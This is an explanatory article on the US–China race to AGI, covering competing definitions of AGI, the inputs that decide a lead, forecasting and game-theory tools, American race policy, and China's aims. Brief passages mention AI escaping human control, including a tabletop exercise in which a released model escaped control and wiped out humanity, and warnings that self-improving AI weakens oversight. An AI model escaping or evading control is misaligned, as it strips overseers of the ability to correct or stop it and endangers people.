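# The US–China race to artificial general intelligence and the scenarios of who gets there first

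## What the race is about and how people study it

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials and company executives describe this as a race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at a human level. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, though since September 2026 the White House has also preferred the word for AI in general. People who speak of a race usually believe that the first country to build AGI would gain wealth and military power that the second could not soon match. This lasting benefit, if it exists, is called the first-mover advantage. Others fear that neither country would win because both would face a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that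 acts against their wishes.

"Race" has no fixed meaning. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, do not agree on a definition, and the collection's editors note that the security analysts Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five AI races between the two countries. One of these is over diffusion, the spread of AI through a country's firms, government and armed forces. A country could build AGI first and still adopt it more slowly than its rival. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AGI would bring power only to a state that found valuable and affordable uses for it.

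### Where the finish line is

The computer scientist Shane Legg coined the term AGI in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Researchers have since defined it in many ways. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness.

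Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a stricter definition. Its new DeepMind Institute defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chair, has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Almost no well-educated adult would pass this test. Legg, who also co-founded DeepMind, accommodates the different standards with a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. Full AGI covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence exceeds that range.

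These differences became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Legg called such declarations premature. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Scores can also depend on how a test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

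More evidence may not end such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 debate over a research team's claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

Which country is first therefore depends on whose definition of AGI is used. Suppose an American model is the first to do most paid office work and a Chinese model is the first to produce a new theory in physics. Each government could claim victory under a respectable definition. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell who is ahead, because a laboratory's best model may not be the one it sells. AGI Society notes that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from an internal model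 more capable than Astra. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. A government might then miss a rival's victory or react to one that had not happened.

Leading figures in the field now expect AGI soon, however they define it. Legg has put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder. In September 2026 the directors of the DeepMind Institute, including Legg and Hassabis, wrote that AI systems still fail at some basic tasks but that they expect those gaps to close soon, Constantin reported. Hassabis, who uses the stricter definition, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, down from the three to five he had given earlier in the year, Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

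### What moves a country ahead

Analysts usually express a country's lead as the number of months its rival would need to match its best models. That lead depends mostly on six inputs.

Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Algorithms are the methods for training and running models, and better ones get more ability out of the same chips. Talent means the people who invent those methods and make them work on thousands of machines at once. Models also need data, including text, code and practice problems whose answers a computer can check. Data centres need a lot of electricity. Developers use money to buy all of these, except where a government forbids the sale.

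A country can make up for a shortage of one input with a surplus of another, within limits. Researchers often combine the first two into a single quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips therefore catches up if its algorithms get ten times as much out of each chip. Something like this alarmed Washington in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed comparably to some of OpenAI's best, at what DeepSeek said was a far lower cost. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes how the release undermined the belief that the US had a comfortable lead. But algorithms spread between developers, and if the rival applies the more efficient method to ten times as many chips, the old gap returns.

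Export controls are American and allied rules that limit China's computing power by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Chinese access to them. AI abilities can also spread between the two countries without any chips being sold, through distillation and open-weight models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities for less than the stronger model cost to develop. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. A country whose companies publish their best models gives up part of its lead, though it may gain users and influence abroad.

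Talent is the input that could change most, because AI systems have begun to supply it. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI. In the strongest version of the idea, as TIME recounts it, a company builds an AI as good as a human software engineer, runs a million copies and makes a decade's worth of progress overnight. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI policy, told the magazine in 2025 that most people in the administration thought the idea of this kind of explosion in progress was overblown.

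A much milder speed-up would still change what a small lead is worth. Suppose two countries progress at the same pace, with one six months ahead, and progress becomes four times as fast once a country's models can do AI research. The leader reaches that point first, and in the six months before the follower reaches it, the leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap in ability is then four times as large. But the follower now also progresses four times as fast, so it needs only six months to reach the leader's current level, and the lead measured in time is still six months.

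People who argue about whether automated research "widens the lead" sometimes measure the lead differently, some by ability and others by months. Almost any speed-up widens the gap in ability, but the gap in months grows only if the leader gets a larger boost than the follower will get at the same stage. The most likely reason for a larger boost is that the leader has more compute, since automated researchers and the experiments they design both run on chips. Distillation, theft or published research would tend to narrow the gap. Much of the case for racing depends on what a country could do with a large but brief advantage in ability.

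Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. They suggest that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems automate more than half of that research. The companies doing the research are best placed to measure how much of it is automated, but competition gives them reasons to keep the figures to themselves.

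### Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and models

Researchers have four main tools for studying how the race might end, and people can easily expect one tool to provide information that only another can.

A forecast attaches probabilities or dates to events. For example, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before, according to Sarma and colleagues. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116, even though the two questions sound alike. Changes of wording within one definition can also shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

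Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. The leaders' record is a reason to take the short timelines from Legg and Hassabis seriously, though it covers only 18 months.

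However, forecasters have to ask separately when AGI will arrive and which country will get there first. A probability alone is of limited use to an official, because knowing that the United States has, say, a 70% chance of being first does not show whether stricter export controls would raise that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the outcome would change under different policies.

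A scenario is one possible story, told in enough detail for readers to test its logic. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and in which China stays months behind. A scenario can expose a step that planners have overlooked, such as the moment when a government must decide whether to slow down while its rival catches up. But it is poor evidence about who will win, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a plot has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole plot has about a 33% chance of happening. Unlikely scenarios can still be useful for planning. As Sarma and colleagues observe, even people who think a conflict over Taiwan is improbable should plan for it.

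In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis, and the organisers record what they decide under pressure. TIME watched 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers play one, Intelligence Rising, in Paris. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories. Neither side spent much on safety. When the game reached 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped control and wiped out humanity.

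The distrust between the teams is evidence of a sort because nobody scripted it, but the extinction is not, because the game's makers wrote into the rules their belief that powerful AI is near and probably dangerous. They admit that the game is a flawed tool for prediction. Another limitation is that an American playing a Chinese leader reveals what Americans expect of Chinese leaders. Governments still use the method. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to play likely American and Chinese moves against each other. The details remain classified.

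In a game theory model, the researcher assumes what each side can do and how much it values each outcome, then works out what rational players would choose instead of having people play the roles. In the simplest version, each country either races or holds back to make its systems safer. The numbers here are invented, and each pair lists the American payoff first, then the Chinese.

| | China holds back | China races |
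|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many people have something like it in mind when they say that neither country can risk stopping.

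The winner of a race may lose control of what it builds. If that risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from the 4 in the table to 2, each government does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do. A race is therefore no longer inevitable, and reassurance and inspections could help prevent one.

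A model of this kind can show exactly which assumptions a conclusion needs, but not whether the payoff is 4 or 2. It can predict who would finish first only if its author has already put in each side's chances.

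## How winning the race became American policy

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026 by the AI news site Transformer, traces how the idea then spread into government. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. ChatGPT came out a month later, and some senior officials came to believe that AGI was near, might arrive suddenly, and would let the first country to have it dominate the others for good. Keeping China from building AGI first became a central purpose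 of the chip controls.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this belief into a full argument in June 2024 in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military value of superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner reasoned that billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence would have a similar advantage. He thought it might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired, by tracking submarines with better sensors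 and sabotaging launchers with tiny drones.

The comparison with 1991 is incomplete because the coalition had already built its guided weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would have designs but still need factories. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build those factories quickly, and thought superhuman hacking might make the factories unnecessary. Much of the disagreement about first-mover advantage is over whether he is right.

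Aschenbrenner also feared what an authoritarian government would do with superintelligence at home. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator with obedient robots, and AI systems to check every citizen for dissent, would not have to fear disobedience or a coup, and the regime could last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know what the right values were, but he wanted to preserve societies that could discover and correct their mistakes. He thought a Chinese victory might end those societies.

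Aschenbrenner also argued that a large American lead would make AI safer. Learning to control systems cleverer than people might require a delay of perhaps six months at a critical point. A country could wait that long and stay ahead if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Instead, he thought the United States should first make its victory certain, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. This plan works only if whoever is ahead stops to do the safety work. Aschenbrenner doubted that competing companies would, which is one reason he wanted the government in charge.

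He called most urgently for secure laboratories. He argued that China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms it lacked. He also wanted the largest data centres to be built on American soil and AI companies to work more closely with the armed forces. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort under government direction.

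By late 2026 private companies were still building the leading American models, and their security fell short of what he had asked for. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) judged in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that this security would often fail against hackers working for a capable state. They also cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had carried out industrial-scale distillation, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

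### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The idea of a government project reached Congress five months after the essay, in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan advisory body. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

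The practical requests were more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which moves an order ahead of others in a supplier's queue. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, pointed out in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the original Manhattan Project and the Moon landings had also relied on contracts with industry.

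The commissioners argued that a country with an early lead in certain technologies would tip the balance of power and profit for decades, but they found that the United States was already ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Their summary of Chinese work on AI covered economic growth, unmanned weapons and military decision-making, but identified no project to build AGI. Kuiken argued from precaution, telling Axios that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

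That is a good reason to prepare early but a weaker reason to race. The argument stands however little evidence there is about China, and a public American crash programme might provoke the Chinese effort that Kuiken feared. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese, but this did not address whether anyone could control it.

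Some of the people most eager to beat China opposed a US Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Less than two months later, Wang joined Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, in arguing against such a project, as Nusca (2025) reported in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*.

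No such programme appears to exist at the end of 2026, and the Commission's own priorities have changed. The first recommendation in its 2025 report was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. This body would combine the offices that run export controls and financial sanctions. The commissioners justified it by citing China's persistent evasion of both, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. In March 2026, the Commission's staff warned in *Two Loops* that even successful controls on training compute might not be enough, because Chinese firms can run open models in factories across the country with less computing power and gather valuable industrial data in the process. A crash programme to build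 AGI would do little to address this concern about diffusion.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, and the model shook Washington's confidence in its lead. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling R1's release AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans they were falling behind. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, went further and told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", as Povolny (2025) recounted in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*.

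People cited R1 in support of their own policy demands. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, before the alarm began, so Sacks was using the model to justify a decision already made. Randall Schriver of the USCC told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" for an administration considering tighter export controls.

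People drew opposite conclusions even from the chips DeepSeek used. The company trained R1 on the H800, a processor that Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell the chip in China. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and the public in both countries discussed the model. A US House committee accused Nvidia of skirting export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented the same hardware as proof that the controls had failed and had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Chinese engineers on the discussion site Zhihu also celebrated R1 but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

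American officials responded to this cheaper model by calling for more energy and faster construction of data centres, according to Liu and Widder. Efficient methods achieve more with more chips, but R1 was evidence that faster development may not lengthen a lead. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, only four months earlier. It kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked and where to put their effort. If they are right, each American advance makes the Chinese one that follows easier.

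### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration made winning its official aim in July 2025, when it published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

Another argument for winning, the one Aschenbrenner had stressed least, is that the winner sets the rules. Its supporters reason that when foreign companies and governments build on American chips and models, they also adopt American technical standards and depend on American suppliers. If they build on Chinese ones, Beijing gains that influence, and it already requires Chinese models to censor sensitive political subjects. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a country that paused for safety might find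 itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

This argument does not depend on AGI being near, and several officials behind the policy doubted that it was. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Sacks said winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. Officials still spoke of a race, but winning now meant selling the most AI rather than building AGI first. The difference matters most for export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to deny China advanced chips because he fears what it could do if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks, too, preferred Chinese AI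 systems to run on American chips, so that China would have less reason to develop its own chips.

In the plan, the administration called for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It also wanted to discourage state AI laws and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. It has acted on much of this. By October 2025 its priority had become exporting the whole American "technology stack" of chips, data storage and models, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of its systems, and said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

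Trump was still using the language of the plan in September 2026, when several AI executives were asking for a slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is hard to say what would count as winning. The administration compares the AI race to the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson object that competition in AI has no such endpoint, and that the only lasting victory would be to disable the rival permanently. A country could hold a valuable share of the market for years, but it would have to keep defending it, as in any other industry.

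### China as an argument at home

American companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation well before the Action Plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

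In 2025 OpenAI used competition with China to argue for looser copyright restrictions on the material that companies use to train their models. It made the proposal in response to a White House request for comments on what should go into the Action Plan. By Transformer's count, the response mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. The company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a passage that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes alongside similar appeals from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI may be right that Chinese developers give copyright less attention. But American companies could pay for licences, and an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars might do so without losing its lead. The case for changing the law depends on how much copyright slows American companies down, which the appeal to China does not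 show.

Opponents of state AI laws also invoked the race with China. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. One lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country in its race with China, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

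Trump then pursued a similar aim by executive order, calling in December 2025 for a uniform federal policy in place of differing state rules. In March 2026 the administration proposed a national framework. It covered child protection and intellectual property but left out the protections against critical harm in the state laws RAISE and TFAIA, according to The Oxford Blue's *How Did AI Turn Political*. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in June that the government had resisted the states' initiatives and passed responsibility to Congress, leaving the race without meaningful regulation (Ferguson, 2026).

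Companies have a legitimate complaint about complying with many different state laws, and it would apply even if China had no AI industry. A single strict federal law would resolve it. Lobbyists who cite competition with China to oppose state rules, and then oppose federal rules too, are objecting to regulation itself.

### Who gains from the story

*An AI race for strategic advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warned that talking about AI as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke attribute the story to American technologists and policymakers. They say the actual race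 to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation and for access to copyrighted data. They also write that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority.

There is plenty of evidence that promoting the race with China is profitable. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts, including a $249 million contract for Scale in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, who sat on the USCC when it recommended the AGI project, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive.

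But a financial connection isn't enough to discredit a view, and most of the views on both sides of this debate have one. Someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would buy shares in chip and energy companies, so Aschenbrenner's fund is as consistent with honest belief as with salesmanship. Transformer, whose history draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder supported two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's China policy.

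A speaker's interests matter most when listeners cannot check a claim. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". The speaker's interests matter less for claims about how AI would affect military power, because people with nothing to sell can examine the reasoning.

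*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a country the power to dominate those without it, a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and some rival is already racing or likely to start. OpenAI's desire for cheaper training data does not make any of these false. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh himself considers it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leading country to keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

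His best argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is therefore that American policy could persuade China to start racing for AGI if it is not already doing so. A government has reason to speed up when its rival promises global dominance, and the rival can then cite that response as proof of a race. American policy may also make it harder for people in China to argue for stricter safety rules. The Action Plan came out in July 2025, at about the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that its opening line had made the case for such rules much harder to argue.

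## Whether China is racing for AGI

China's leading AI companies say they want to build AGI, while the government's plans are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and schools to use AI. Analysts disagree about which better predicts what the country will do.

### What Beijing has planned

The 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China could meet that goal with better research and more successful companies, without building AGI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an action plan for AI Plus, the most important current programme. The plan promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. Its main numerical targets are for smart devices, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and similar applications to pass 70% adoption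 by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the thinking behind AI Plus to Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Sheehan said that President Xi Jinping expects AI to help a huge number of industries, and that it is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. Americans tend to read every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders look at the same events without assuming that it is close. According to *American Affairs*, the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so there is no finish line and a country gains by using AI widely.

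China's restraint in its dealings with Washington may also suggest that Beijing is not prioritising AGI. In spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a Washington panel why the race had not done more to destabilise relations. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were predicting, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. Rinehart (2025) recounts the question in *China's AI Strategy* and answers that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. Alternatively, Xi may have believed the laboratories but thought that China could catch up.

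### What the laboratories want

The clearest statement of a Chinese company's aims comes from a leaked transcript of a closed-door meeting in May 2026, at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for nearly four hours. The transcript spread online in July, and a firm that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to the newspaper National Business Daily that it was genuine (Li and Wen, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line of research towards AGI and that its products are by-products of that work. It does not make video generators, because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence.

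Liang described progress as a staircase. The step in 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the step in 2026 was agents. The next is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as an employee does. Liang expects a model with this ability to be able to do almost everything people can, including developing its own successor. Robots that work in homes would come later. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), a collection of his remarks by elsewhere, adds that he wants DeepSeek's next model to be useful to its own developers first, because he considers this the fastest way to AGI. American companies are also pursuing this approach, automated AI research.

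Liang was speaking to investors whose money he wanted, and the promise of AGI is a convenient excuse for small profits. But he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek's first outside funding round in June, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in total, according to Zheng (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出*. Liang also said that his staff rarely work overtime, because research needs a relaxed atmosphere.

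Other companies have similar ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, considers self-improving AI a critical path to AGI and warns that it would make human oversight harder, as Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a five-stage route to self-improving AI, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

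In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports an impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception. If that is right, these companies have much less reason to race, because Aschenbrenner's argument for lasting dominance depends on systems far better than people. A company that expects AI to level off near human ability has less to fear from coming second.

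### Chan's several races

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but said that Chinese officials and the industry as a whole were more focused on other kinds of progress. His Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to shortages as well as government priorities.

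One of these races is for efficiency. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, so they try to get the same results with less computation. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into parts and runs only some of them for each fragment of text. Another method, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely so they take up less memory. American companies use both methods, but Chan considers efficiency more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have less choice.

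A second race is for users, and Chinese companies compete in it by publishing open-weight models. Chan's evidence is that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan also sees a race in "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. Embodied AI is a priority of China's latest Five-Year Plan and of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

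Spending also supports Chan's case. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual figure. This gap suggests that China isn't racing for AGI, provided that it could spend more if it chose to.

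But much of it was not a free choice, and Liang's remarks suggest that DeepSeek would build larger models if it could. He told investors that he believes in scale, and that the size of DeepSeek's models reflects its resources rather than what he thinks is sufficient. He said that greater efficiency lets a company train a larger model when computing power is limited. Efficiency is therefore part of DeepSeek's effort to build AGI.

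Robotics is also ambiguous evidence. *China's Embodied AI* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China supports embodied AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world. Qian suspects that each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, which is chips in the United States and factories in China. An American analyst looking only for enormous data centres could therefore overlook an AGI project built around robots. It is unclear whether that route would work, and Liang expects capable robots to come after AI that can improve itself.

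Adoption is better evidence for Chan's view. An advanced chip running a customer service agent or a hospital's diagnostic tool cannot be used to train a larger model. A government racing for AGI with too few chips would probably save them for research, but AI Plus increases demand for chips in everyday uses.

### The case that the race has begun

Johnson (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same policies in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. He argues that the city of Beijing and several provinces began writing AGI into their programmes in 2020, and that AI Plus then linked it to national targets. In his account, the Communist Party wants breakthroughs because they give it control of the most important technology, and adoption because it brings in money and public support, and each helps the other.

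Some of this disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Chan points out in his newsletter, High Capacity, that a Beijing city policy with the term in its title offers the usual support for computing, data and applications but does not describe a radical transformation of society. He finds that officials use the words for AI and AGI almost interchangeably. If so, counting how often the term appears reveals little about what the government is trying to build.

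Officials do sometimes distinguish AGI from general-purpose models, however. Qian quotes a policy document that encourages researchers to work on agents, embodied AI and several other technologies, and to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose models. Officials evidently meant something more ambitious by AGI, but the passage lists it as one research direction among several and sets no deadline for it.

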